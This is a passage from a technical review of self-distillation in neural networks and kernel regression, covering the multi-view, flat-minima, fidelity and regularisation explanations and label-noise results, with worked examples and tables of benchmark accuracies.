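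A network with different starting weights may learn headlights instead. Among ten independent networks, the chance that none has learned a given feature is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, therefore recognises nearly every image. Under the theorem, its error is at most 0.01μ.

Distillation can teach a single network the feature it misses when trained on labels. A network that recognises wheels already classifies almost all its training images correctly, so the labels provide almost no further training signal. But some cats have eyes that look a little like headlights, and a teacher that recognises headlights will give those cat images a small probability of being cars. To match that probability, the student must learn to respond to headlights too.

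In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network that has learned one feature of each class. The student learns one feature because of its own starting weights, and it also learns the teacher's feature if that is different. A test image that shows only one feature is misclassified only if neither network learned that feature on its own, which has a probability of 1/4. The error is therefore about 0.25μ, and the theorem guarantees at most 0.26μ. Allen-Zhu and Li describe self-distillation as forming an ensemble of two networks and distilling it into one.

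The theorem assumes that the two features of each class are about equally strong and that the student trains first on the labels, then on the teacher's predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that in practice this order gave almost the same test accuracy as the usual procedure.

### How well the theory fits the data

The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-100 for four of the six networks that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. The single-network figures are averages over ten runs.

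| Network | Single network | Self-distilled student | Student of the ensemble | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 73.14% | 73.74% | 76.85% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 78.12% | 79.03% | 81.13% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 82.25% | 82.67% | 83.18% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 83.56% | 83.81% | 84.69% |

The theory predicts that self-distillation gives about half the gain of a large ensemble. Across the six networks, self-distillation gave an average of 52% of that gain, ranging from 29% for ResNet-34 to 70% for ResNet-16-10. The theory is less accurate for students distilled from the ensemble, which it predicts will be as accurate as the ensemble. The ResNet-34 student got only 40% of the ensemble's gain. If missing features explain the gains, they account for only about 3 to 5 of ResNet-34's 28 percentage points of error.

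Allen-Zhu and Li also tried to rule out other reasons why ensembles help. Ten ResNet-34s trained jointly as one large network reached 68.88% accuracy, worse than a single network, so the benefit does not come from having more parameters. In another experiment, they gave each of eight networks a different eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. For one architecture, the networks' average accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 76.9%, so an eighth of the channels was enough to recognise most images. The ensemble's accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%.

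The theorem implies that combining students distilled from the same ensemble gives no further gain, because each student already has all the features. For ResNet-34, combining them gave a gain of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for networks trained on labels. The students were more alike than the networks trained on labels, but less alike than the theorem implies.

The most distinctive evidence comes from kernel models, whose features do not change during training. If self-distillation works by transferring learned features, it should not help these models. Allen-Zhu and Li tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. Self-distillation improved three and made six worse. For example, one model's accuracy fell from 76.66% to 74.46%, and another's rose from 74.21% to 75.66%. Self-distillation also made all four models they tested on CIFAR-100 worse. Ensembles improved kernel models, but training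 the combined model jointly worked better, so these ensembles helped by supplying more features to choose from.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-distillation. For kernel models, the accuracy before distillation was the best of ten runs, whereas for ordinary networks it was the average. Some of the drops in accuracy may therefore come from comparing a typical student with an unusually good teacher, although the drop from 31.90% to 27.64% in one CIFAR-100 model is probably too large to explain this way.

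### Stronger teachers and repeated rounds

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, pointed out that many teachers in earlier studies had been poorly trained. On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 reached 93.65% accuracy and its self-distilled student 94.21%. Pham and colleagues tuned the training settings and reached 95.57% with a smaller ResNet-18 trained on labels alone. They wanted to know whether self-distillation would still improve on such a teacher, and whether further rounds would help more.

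The table gives their average test accuracies on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a mixing weight of 0.5. "Augmented" means the training images were masked and distorted more heavily than usual. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an alternative to self-distillation.

| Network | Images | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% | 96.25% |
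| ResNet-18 | Augmented | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% | 97.42% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% | 95.02% |
| VGG16 | Augmented | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% | 96.61% |

They repeated the experiment with mixing weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for a total of twelve settings. The first round raised accuracy in eleven of them, but the gains of 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points were not much larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy rose in every round in only two settings. On CIFAR-100 the first round raised accuracy more, from 76.30% to 77.73% with standard images and from 78.22% to 80.71% with augmented ones.

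Pham and colleagues see the later rounds as evidence against the multi-view theory, because accuracy should keep rising if each student adds its own features to those of its teacher. But the theory also implies diminishing returns. With two equally likely features, each round would halve the chance of missing one, so a first gain of 0.27 points would be followed by gains of about 0.13 and 0.07. Gains that small would be hard to detect in three runs, and Allen-Zhu and Li had themselves reported that repeated rounds added very little.

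The theory explains the results for standard images less well. In round 2, accuracy fell back to about the level of the original teacher for both networks and all three mixing weights. A student that kept its teacher's features would not lose accuracy like this. Too much regularisation could cause this drop, because regularisation that helps at first becomes harmful when repeated.

Pham and colleagues also found that an ensemble of networks trained independently on the labels was more accurate than one that averaged the predictions of successive rounds of self-distillation, as Furlanello and colleagues had done. This result fits the multi-view theory better. If students inherit features from their teachers, networks from successive rounds should differ less from one another than independently trained ones.

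### Flat minima

Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation works by leading the student to a flatter minimum. They measured the loss's largest curvature in any direction and its total curvature over all directions. On CIFAR-10, both measures were lower for round-1 students than for their teachers. In later rounds, both fluctuated around the round-1 level, which is roughly consistent with the lack of steady gains in accuracy.

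Their comparison with SAM weakens the explanation. SAM directly targets flat minima by minimising the highest loss found in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. The self-distilled students reached flatter minima than the networks trained with SAM, yet on standard images with ResNet-18, SAM's accuracy was 96.25% and the best student average was 95.84%. If flatness determined accuracy, the students should have been more accurate.

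Results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, don't fit either. The teacher had an accuracy of 95.23% and a total curvature of 198. The round-1 student was more accurate, at 95.94%, but slightly less flat, with a curvature of 206. In round 2, curvature fell to 99 and accuracy to 95.67%. On CIFAR-10, the teachers trained on augmented images were more accurate but less flat than those trained on standard images.

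The match is poor partly because curvature depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself. In the earlier two-parameter model, for example, minima with very different curvatures gave the same predictions. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that flatness alone does not guarantee good predictions. Even where students do reach flatter minima, their flatness does not explain what in the teacher's predictions led them there.

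### Students that do not match their teachers

A student that reproduced its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) therefore measured fidelity separately from accuracy. Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions on test images match its teacher's.

In one experiment, a small network trained on 200 MNIST digits reached a test accuracy of about 85%. An identical student then learned from this teacher's predictions on all 60,000 training digits and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on more than 99% of the test set, and the student was no more accurate than the teacher.

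For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the student agreed with its teacher far less often. Adding artificial images to the student's training set raised the agreement a little, but the student's accuracy, which had been above the teacher's, fell towards the teacher's level. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, extra images improved both agreement and accuracy, because the student had more to gain from copying a better teacher.

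Stanton and colleagues found that students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images, although they had the same architecture and so were capable of it. They identified optimisation as a key obstacle. The training procedure therefore still shapes the student when the targets come from a teacher, and theories that assume a perfect fit to those targets are incomplete.

An experiment by Furlanello and colleagues also shows that a student's success depends little on copying its teacher. They trained a DenseNet on the predictions of a wide residual network whose error on CIFAR-100 was 19.08%. The DenseNet's error was 16.79%, lower than both its teacher's and the 17.69% that the same DenseNet reached when trained on labels. It did almost as well as a DenseNet trained on another DenseNet's predictions.

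Most of the explanations are compatible with a student that copies its teacher imperfectly. The multi-view theory predicts that the student will disagree with its teacher on images where its own features help, while the regularisation accounts predict disagreement where the teacher has fitted noise. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which images the student and teacher disagree on, which cannot be determined from fidelity alone.

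### Which explanations conflict

The multi-view and regularisation explanations disagree mainly about whether self-distillation needs learned features. If the multi-view theory explains the whole benefit, self-distillation should fail when features are fixed, whereas it should still work if the benefit comes from regularisation. Mobahi and colleagues proved that self-distillation regularises kernel regression, where the features are fixed.

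The failures of kernel models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are consistent with that theorem. Stronger regularisation improves a model that overfits but harms one that is already regularised enough, so a mixture of gains and losses is roughly what one would expect. However, the experiments make it unlikely that the same mechanism explains why residual networks improve consistently on the same images.

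Both mechanisms could operate in one network. In Furlanello and colleagues' experiment, the shuffled predictions, which contain no information about similar classes, still gave 0.4 of the 1.0 percentage point improvement, and softer targets are the natural explanation for that part. The rest could come from features that the student learned by matching the teacher's wrong-class probabilities. The effect of data augmentation is harder to explain by either mechanism. On CIFAR-100, Pham and colleagues found that self-distillation gave a larger gain with augmented images than without them. Augmentation should leave less for self-distillation to add, because it is itself a regulariser and because, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, random cropping may force a network to learn more features.

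More recent evidence supports the transfer of features but does not settle the matter. Lanzillotta and colleagues used the learned features of students and teachers to compute how similar images were to one another, then compared the results. Distilled students matched their teachers much more closely than students trained on labels did, especially when the students had few images. In those cases, the teachers had learned from more data than the students. The multi-view theory of self-distillation requires that a student with the same data as its teacher end up with the features of both networks, which the comparison did not test.

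## Self-distillation as stronger regularisation in kernel regression, 2020–2021

When the features are fixed, any benefit of self-distillation must come from regularisation. Mobahi and colleagues worked out how pure self-distillation changes a kernel ridge fit, and most of the calculation requires only the shrinkage factor d/(d + λ).

### One more factor in every round

Let z be the size of the labels' component in one eigendirection. Round 0 is an ordinary ridge fit, which keeps z · d/(d + λ). This prediction becomes the student's target. The student has the same kernel and the same training inputs, so its eigendirections and eigenvalues are those of the teacher, and it keeps a fraction d/(d + λ) of its target. With the same λ throughout, the component left after round t is

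z · (d/(d + λ))^(t+1).

The exponent is t + 1 because the original fit also contributes a factor. Strong directions have factors close to 1 and can remain large after many multiplications, while weak directions soon shrink towards zero. The table gives the fraction of the signal that each fit keeps.

| Fit | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Round 1, λ = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
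| Round 3, λ = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.00007 |
| Single ridge fit, λ = 0.464 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The last row shows a single ridge fit whose penalty is chosen to keep as much of the strongest direction as round 3 does. This fit keeps nearly three times as much of the direction with d = 0.1 as round 3, so self-distillation is not equivalent to a larger penalty. No single penalty could match round 3 in both directions. As λ grows from zero, the ratio between the fractions that a ridge fit keeps of them rises from 1 towards 10, the ratio of their eigenvalues. After three rounds of self-distillation the ratio is 10.9, and further rounds increase it without limit.

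A sharper cut-off helps if the weak directions contain mostly noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in every direction, one direction with d = 1 has a squared signal of 20, and ten directions with d = 0.1 have no signal. The expected squared error at the training inputs, summed over the eleven directions, is 3.5 for the original fit with λ = 0.1. It falls to 1.9 in round 1, then rises to 2.0, 2.5 and 3.3 in the next three rounds, because the first round removes most of the noise and later rounds mainly remove signal. In this example, one round of self-distillation also beats the best single ridge fit, which has an error of 2.3. But if each of the ten weak directions had a squared signal of 4, the first round would raise the error in each of them from 1.25 to 2.3.

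### A fixed error tolerance

Mobahi and colleagues set a tolerance ε on the mean squared error rather than holding λ fixed. They then find the smallest function, as measured by the kernel, whose error on the current targets is at most ε. They use a tolerance because people who train large models can usually choose how closely to fit the targets, whereas it is unclear which λ a given stopping point corresponds to.

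The tolerance determines λ in each round. A ridge fit misses a fraction λ/(d + λ) of the target in each direction, so λ has to satisfy

(1/n) Σ z²(λ/(d + λ))² = ε

where n is the number of training examples and the sum runs over all the directions. Each round makes the components z smaller. To miss the same total amount of a smaller target, the next fit has to miss a larger share of it, which requires a larger λ. The penalty therefore grows from round to round, on top of the accumulating factors.

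Eventually the mean squared target falls to ε or below. The zero function then meets the tolerance, and since no function is smaller, the fit collapses to zero and stays there. Let ρ be the root-mean-square label divided by √ε, and κ the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Mobahi and colleagues proved that the fit survives at least

(ρ − 1)/κ

rounds. The guarantee is weak when κ is large, as it often is for kernels. With ρ = 10 and κ = 100 it does not cover even one round.

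The triangle inequality gives a better bound. Each fit lies exactly √(nε) from its targets, so the length of the target vector falls by at most √(nε) per round. In units of √(nε), that length starts at ρ and must drop to 1 before the fit collapses, so collapse takes at least ρ − 1 rounds whatever the eigenvalues are.

The sparsity theorem concerns the ratio between the fractions that the fit keeps in a strong direction, with eigenvalue d_s, and a weak one, with eigenvalue d_w. One fit contributes a ratio of (1 + λ/d_w)/(1 + λ/d_s), which is above 1 and grows with λ. Mobahi and colleagues showed that λ is always at least d_min/(ρ − 1), where d_min is the smallest eigenvalue. After t fits, counting the original one, the ratio is therefore at least

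((ρ − 1 + d_min/d_w)/(ρ − 1 + d_min/d_s))^t.

The paper concludes that self-distillation progressively limits the number of directions that the solution uses. The solution becomes sparse only in a relative sense. No factor reaches zero before the collapse, but the weak directions become negligible beside the strong ones. The bound greatly understates this effect. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and ρ = 10, it guarantees only 1% growth per fit in the ratio between the two strongest directions. The conclusion doesn't depend on the bound, because the exact product of factors already shows that the ratio increases with every fit.

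Mobahi and colleagues also proved that a smaller tolerance raises the sparsity that their bounds guarantee by the last guaranteed round. A smaller tolerance weakens the regularisation in each round but allows more rounds. When λ is much smaller than d, each round's factor is close to e^(−λ/d), and over many rounds the factors multiply to about e^(−Λ/d), where Λ is the sum of the penalties. A long series of weakly regularised rounds that keeps 0.68 of the direction with d = 1 keeps only 0.02 of the one with d = 0.1, compared with 0.06 for the four fits in the table. The tolerance cannot be zero, though, because a teacher that interpolates returns the labels unchanged.

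### The same function from a different kernel

One can also get the result of several rounds from a single ridge fit by changing the kernel. The new kernel has the same eigendirections, but each eigenvalue d becomes

d† = λ₀/((1 + λ₀/d)(1 + λ₁/d)…(1 + λ_t/d) − 1)

where λ₀ to λ_t are the penalties used in rounds 0 to t. This formula comes from setting d†/(d† + λ₀) equal to the accumulated product of shrinkage factors. In the example with λ = 0.1, three rounds turn the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 into 0.22, 0.0067 and 0.000007. The strongest direction was ten times as strong as the next one and is now 32 times as strong.

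Mobahi and colleagues use the equivalence to apply existing generalisation bounds for kernel ridge regression. One bound on the generalisation gap depends on the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues, which falls from 1.05 to 0.47 in the example. A smaller gap does not guarantee better predictions, because the error on the original labels rises in every round. The standard bounds also assume a kernel chosen without looking at the labels, but when ε is fixed, the penalties and therefore the new kernel depend on the labels.

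### A noisy sine wave and CIFAR

Mobahi and colleagues illustrated the theory with eleven evenly spaced points on one period of a sine wave, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the labels. Their kernel penalises curvature. Without regularisation, the curve overfitted the noisy labels. Self-distillation first brought the curve closer to the sine wave, then flattened it too much, and the fit collapsed after round 3.

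For the labels and the tolerance of 0.045 in the published code, ρ is about 3.6, so the triangle inequality guarantees that the fits in rounds 0, 1 and 2 are not zero. The bound (ρ − 1)/κ guarantees nothing in this example because κ is infinite. Two of the training points lie at the ends of the interval, where the kernel forces every function to be zero, so two eigenvalues are zero.

They then trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using pure self-distillation for more than ten rounds and averaging over ten chains of models. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy first rose and then declined. The pattern was similar with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and for a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100 with squared error.

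How soon the decline begins evidently depends on the set-up. Zhang and Sabuncu saw accuracy on CIFAR-100 generally rise over ten rounds, whereas Pham and colleagues saw it fall back in round 2 on CIFAR-10. Such differences are not surprising, because in kernel regression the turning point depends on how much noise the first fit retains and how strong its penalty is. This makes the prediction hard to refute, since a rise, a fall, or a rise followed by a fall would all be consistent with it.

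Two of the results are harder to reconcile with the theory. On CIFAR-10, the loss on the original training labels first fell and later rose, whereas with a fixed kernel it could only rise, because every round shrinks the fit further from the labels. In another experiment, Mobahi and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely class. These hard labels differed from the original labels for only a small fraction of the images, but self-distillation still improved test accuracy. The shrinkage calculation does not cover this case, because rounding a prediction to the nearest class undoes most of the shrinkage.

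### Does early stopping do the opposite?

Self-distillation and early stopping both lower training accuracy, but Mobahi and colleagues argue that early stopping does the opposite of the sparsification produced by self-distillation. They define early stopping as a single fit with a larger tolerance, which in kernel regression means a larger λ. If λ is small, all the shrinkage factors are close to 1. If λ is very large, each factor is close to d/λ, and so is roughly proportional to its eigenvalue d. Early stopping therefore at best preserves the pattern of the eigenvalues, and otherwise makes it more even.

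This shows that the two regularisers differ, but "opposite" is misleading because the comparison is with the eigenvalues themselves, not with a fit that stopped later. Raising the tolerance moves the factors from nearly equal towards proportional to the eigenvalues. Stopping earlier therefore also favours the directions with large eigenvalues, but a single ridge fit cannot favour them more than in proportion to their eigenvalues. Self-distillation favours the same directions and can exceed that limit.

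Early stopping more often means ending gradient descent after a limited number of steps. Mobahi and colleagues set this version aside because their analysis does not involve an optimiser. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, took it up, with Mobahi as one of the co-authors. Under gradient flow from zero, a linear model that stops at time T has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−dT) of the signal in each direction. A student that trains for time T′ on this teacher's predictions has learned

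(1 − e^(−dT′))(1 − e^(−dT)).

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that if a student and a model trained on the labels have learned the same fraction of a strong direction, the student has learned less of a weaker one. For example, a model trained on the labels that has learned 0.68 of the direction with d = 1 has learned 0.11 of the direction with d = 0.1. A student that has trained for as long as its teacher and learned the same 0.68 has learned only 0.03 of the weaker direction. They conclude that self-distillation amplifies the effect of early stopping under gradient descent, and that the earlier claim holds only when no gradient descent is involved.

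According to both papers, self-distillation is not equivalent to early stopping. Mobahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by recording each student's loss on the original training labels. They trained new networks on those labels and stopped each one when it reached a recorded loss. The test accuracies of these networks differed from those of the corresponding students, for both squared error and cross-entropy. However, the experiment does not test their argument about sparsity, because the networks stopped partway through gradient descent, which the argument does not cover.

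### Keeping the original labels in the mix

Pure self-distillation eventually destroys the fit because only round 0 uses the labels. In *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, Borup and Andersen (2021) study what happens when every student also trains on the labels. They hold λ fixed and give the teacher's predictions a mixing weight ξ between 0 and 1.

Let k be the shrinkage factor d/(d + λ), and B_t the fraction of the label signal that the fit keeps after round t. The target in round t contains a share 1 − ξ of the original signal and a share ξ of what the teacher kept, so

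B_t = k(1 − ξ + ξB_{t−1}).

If the fraction settles down, its limit B must satisfy B = k(1 − ξ + ξB), which gives B = k(1 − ξ)/(1 − ξk). Putting in k = d/(d + λ) and multiplying the top and bottom by d + λ gives

B = d(1 − ξ)/(d(1 − ξ) + λ) = d/(d + λ/(1 − ξ)).

This is the shrinkage factor of an ordinary ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − ξ). The fraction converges because each round multiplies its distance from the limit by ξk, which is less than 1. Borup and Andersen proved that infinitely many rounds give this ridge fit at new inputs as well as training inputs.

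With λ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.75, the limiting penalty is 0.4. In the direction with d = 1, successive fits keep 0.91, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78 of the signal, approaching 0.71. In the direction with d = 0.1, they keep 0.50, 0.31, 0.24 and 0.22, approaching 0.20. Lowering ξ to 0.5 would reduce the limiting penalty to 0.2. As ξ approaches 1, the limiting penalty grows without bound and the fit approaches zero, as in pure self-distillation.

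With a fixed weight, repeating the procedure indefinitely produces a fit that a larger ridge penalty could also produce. Any advantage over ridge regression must therefore come from stopping after a few rounds or changing the weight. In the example, the ratio between the two directions reaches 3.67 in rounds 4 and 5, then falls back to 3.57. Borup and Andersen prove that when the student's training includes the labels, further rounds need not make the fit sparser, and they give a condition that predicts whether the next round will.

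Keeping some weight on the original labels can also stop a fit with a fixed tolerance from collapsing to zero. If that weight is 1 − ξ, the zero function's error on the mixed objective is at least 1 − ξ times the mean squared label. When this bound exceeds the tolerance ε, the zero function never meets the tolerance, however many rounds there are. For the sine labels of Mobahi and colleagues, a weight of about 8% on the original labels would be enough.

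Borup and Andersen repeated the sine experiment with a different kernel and λ = 0.2. Pure self-distillation first improved the fit and then flattened the curve. With ξ = 0.75, the curve changed less between rounds and had almost converged after six fits. When they chose the best weight for each round, the curve hardly changed after the first round of self-distillation.

They also trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with mixing weights ξ from 0.1 to 1, repeating each chain with four random seeds. Test accuracy generally fell over the rounds when ξ was 0.6 or above and generally rose when it was smaller, though the gains were small when ξ was close to zero. The best values were between 0.3 and 0.5. The networks trained for only 75 epochs, too few to overfit the training data, so they probably needed less extra regularisation than networks trained to convergence. Later work on kernel and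 linear models tunes the weight, and Dang and colleagues proved that the expected test error never rises if the best weight is used in each round.

### What the theory leaves out

In the kernel theory, self-distillation amplifies a regulariser that the model already has. A network trained on images may be regularised by weight decay, as the CIFAR networks of Mobahi and colleagues were, or by early stopping, which ends training before the network's outputs match the targets exactly. For linear models, it seems safe to extend the theory from explicit penalties to early stopping, since *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) lists a large literature connecting the two.

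Cross-entropy changes the analysis more. With squared error, each direction evolves independently. Cross-entropy first passes the model's outputs through a nonlinear function, so the directions interact and a simple factor no longer describes how each one changes per round. In classification, shrinking all of a model's class scores equally, for example by half, lowers its confidence but leaves its predicted classes unchanged, so self-distillation can improve accuracy only by changing the balance between directions.

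Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this change of balance in networks trained with cross-entropy. They projected the first-layer weights of a fully connected network onto pairs of eigendirections of the input data, and tracked these projections as the network trained on MNIST. In almost all the pairs, the student favoured the stronger direction more than the teacher did. They found a similar pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence that the kernel result applies to ordinary networks, although most of it concerns only the first layer.

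We can also use their accuracy figures to check whether self-distillation helps models that overfit and harms those that do not, as we would expect of a regulariser. The table shows some of their results for students with the same architecture as their teachers. They took RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained it further to classify film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), sort news stories by topic (AGNews) and recognise duplicate questions (QQP). The gap is the teacher's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, in percentage points.

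| Data set and network | Teacher, training | Teacher, test | Gap | Student, training | Student, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | 99.97% | 54.32% | 45.7 | 99.96% | 56.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 98.62% | 66.00% | 32.6 | 94.84% | 66.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 99.97% | 72.52% | 27.5 | 97.01% | 74.55% |
| IMDB, small RoBERTa | 100.0% | 90.4% | 9.6 | 99.1% | 91.0% |
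| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 100.0% | 93.72% | 6.3 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| AGNews, small RoBERTa | 96.3% | 93.6% | 2.7 | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| QQP, medium RoBERTa | 92.3% | 89.7% | 2.6 | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| QQP, small RoBERTa | 85.0% | 83.5% | 1.5 | 83.2% | 82.5% |

Self-distillation improved the five models with the largest gaps and harmed the other three, as the theory would suggest. Nagarajan and colleagues instead propose that self-distillation does harm when the teacher fits the training labels too poorly. In a controlled test on CIFAR-100, students improved with a teacher that fitted all the training images and got worse with one that fitted only half of them. The two explanations are hard to separate in the table because the teachers with small gaps also had lower training accuracy. They may be largely the same explanation, since if a teacher has not yet learned some important directions, its student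 learns even less of them.

The MobileNet result fits less well, because the student gained two points of test accuracy while fitting the training labels as well as its teacher did. A regulariser could produce this result by lowering the network's confidence without changing its predicted classes on the training images, but the gain could also come from the student learning better features.

The kernel theory keeps the kernel fixed, so it cannot describe a network learning better features. Its shrinkage factors therefore neither support nor contradict the multi-view theory's claim that students learn features from their teachers. Mobahi and colleagues justify the fixed kernel by appealing to the neural tangent kernel, but acknowledge that networks of ordinary width may not follow it.

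The theory also does not guarantee that self-distillation will improve kernel models, and most of Allen-Zhu and Li's got worse. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) finds that even well-tuned self-distillation has no advantage over ridge regression when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Self-distillation helped in the example with ten noisy directions because the signal was strong in one direction and absent from the rest. Standard image data sets have few wrong labels, so extra rounds may have little label noise to remove. If the gains come from regularisation, they should be larger when many labels are wrong.

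## Self-distillation when labels are wrong, 2023–2025

A regularised teacher cannot reproduce every label, so its prediction for a training example depends partly on the labels of similar examples. When most of those labels are correct, the teacher's prediction for a mislabelled example can be closer to the true label than the given label is.

### Ten similar mangoes

Suppose the shopper has ten nearly identical mangoes, all good, but has labelled eight +1 (good) and two −1 (bad). Let the kernel similarity be 1 between a mango and itself and 0.9 between any two different mangoes. The table of similarities has one strong eigendirection, the average of the ten labels, with d = 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. The other nine directions describe how individual labels differ from the average, and each has d = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

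The average label is 0.6, so the correct labels lie 0.4 above it and the wrong ones 1.6 below. With λ = 0.1, a ridge fit keeps 9.1/9.2 = 0.989 of the average and half of each difference. The teacher therefore predicts 0.593 + 0.2 = 0.793 for the correctly labelled mangoes and 0.593 − 0.8 = −0.207 for the other two. It still gets those two wrong, but −0.207 is a better target than −1. A student with ξ = 1 and the same λ halves the differences again, predicting 0.69 and 0.19, so it gets all ten right.

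With ξ = 2, the student's target is twice the teacher's prediction, with the label then subtracted. This is about 0.59 for all ten mangoes, whether their labels were right or wrong, because the negative weight on each label cancels its remaining influence on the teacher's prediction for that mango.

For an eleventh mango with the same similarity to the other ten, the teacher already predicts 0.59, because that mango has no wrong label of its own. In this example, self-distillation has corrected the training labels without improving predictions for new examples. It can improve those predictions only if the data are less uniform, so that a wrong label affects some new examples more than others.

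### The best student and the best ridge fit

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, calculated the effect on ridge regression, measuring the error in the fitted coefficients. In a direction with shrinkage factor k, a student with mixing weight ξ keeps a fraction

f = k(1 − ξ(1 − k))

of both signal and noise. If θ is the true coefficient in that direction and σ² the variance of the label noise, the expected squared error there is

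(1 − f)²θ² + f²σ²/d.

Raising ξ from 0 to 1 lowers f, so the student fits less of the noise but also less of the signal. The best ξ increases with the noise variance and can exceed 1. When the noise is much larger than the signal, the best coefficients are close to zero. In a single direction, f is still k² at ξ = 1 and reaches zero at ξ = 1/(1 − k), which is always above 1. With several directions, the best ξ under very heavy noise lies between the values that suit each direction, so it is also above 1. Das and Sanghavi describe using ξ > 1 as "anti-learning" the observed labels.

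So far λ is fixed, and a student might win only because the teacher's penalty was too weak. A harder test is whether the best student, with both λ and ξ tuned, beats the best teacher, with λ tuned. At the teacher's best λ, the best ξ is zero, so any gain requires a different λ. Das and Sanghavi proved that the best student wins if

Σ d_i d_j (d_i − d_j)(θ_i² − θ_j²)/((λ + d_i)⁴(λ + d_j)⁴) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of directions and λ is the teacher's best penalty. A pair contributes a positive term when the stronger direction also has the larger true coefficient. The student therefore has an advantage when the signal is concentrated in the strong directions. Das and Sanghavi also proved that in some problems the best student never beats the best teacher, whatever the noise level.

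For example, suppose the noise variance is 0.1, a direction with d = 1 has a true coefficient of 1, and a direction with d = 0.1 has a true coefficient of 0. The best ridge fit has λ ≈ 0.36 and an expected squared error of 0.171. A student with λ = 0.05 and ξ = 3 keeps 82% of the first direction and none of the second, and has an expected squared error of 0.100.

### Two classes with flipped labels

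Das and Sanghavi also analysed logistic regression with a ridge penalty, using two classes of equal size in which a fraction p of the labels is wrong. Two examples have similarity c if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. Here k is the fraction of an example's own difference from the class average that remains after one fit (0.5 in the mango example). For a mislabelled example, the teacher gives the true class a probability of about (1 − p)(1 − k), and a student with ξ = 1 gives it about (1 − p)(1 − k²). The prediction is right when this probability exceeds one half. With k = 0.23, the teacher classifies mislabelled examples correctly up to p ≈ 0.35, and the student does so up to p ≈ 0.47.

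The theorem covers a narrower range because the proof has to control the error of treating the logistic function as a straight line. Let n be the number of examples per class and r = (1 − c)/(8nλ), which is roughly k/(1 − k). For r between 0.10 and 0.54, the student gets every example right and the teacher gets every mislabelled example wrong if p is above both

(1.08 − r)/2.08 and (1 + r)/3.7

and below

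1 − 0.51(1 + r)²/(1 + 2r).

For r = 0.3, this means between 37.5% and 46.1% wrong labels. At 40%, the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the student's is 100%. With few enough wrong labels, both models are perfect, and with too many, both fail on every mislabelled example.

The paper describes these as population accuracies, but the proof treats the training set as the whole population. A new example would have no wrong label of its own, so the teacher would classify it correctly for any p below one half. The theorem is therefore about correcting training labels, and evidence of better predictions on new data has to come from experiments.

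### Networks trained on corrupted labels

Das and Sanghavi trained only a final layer on top of frozen networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy a student with ξ = 1 gained over its teacher, using features from a ResNet-34. Random errors could change a label to any other class. On CIFAR-100, errors between similar classes changed a label to another class in the same group, such as another kind of fish. On the other two data sets, they changed it to one of the five classes most easily confused with the true one, as measured with a teacher trained on the original labels.

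| Data set | Type of error | No added errors | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Random | −0.04 | 2.51 | 6.14 | 8.54 |
| Caltech-256 | Similar classes | −0.04 | 2.32 | 5.08 | 5.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | −0.23 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar classes | −0.23 | 1.19 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| Food-101 | Random | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| Food-101 | Similar classes | −0.37 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

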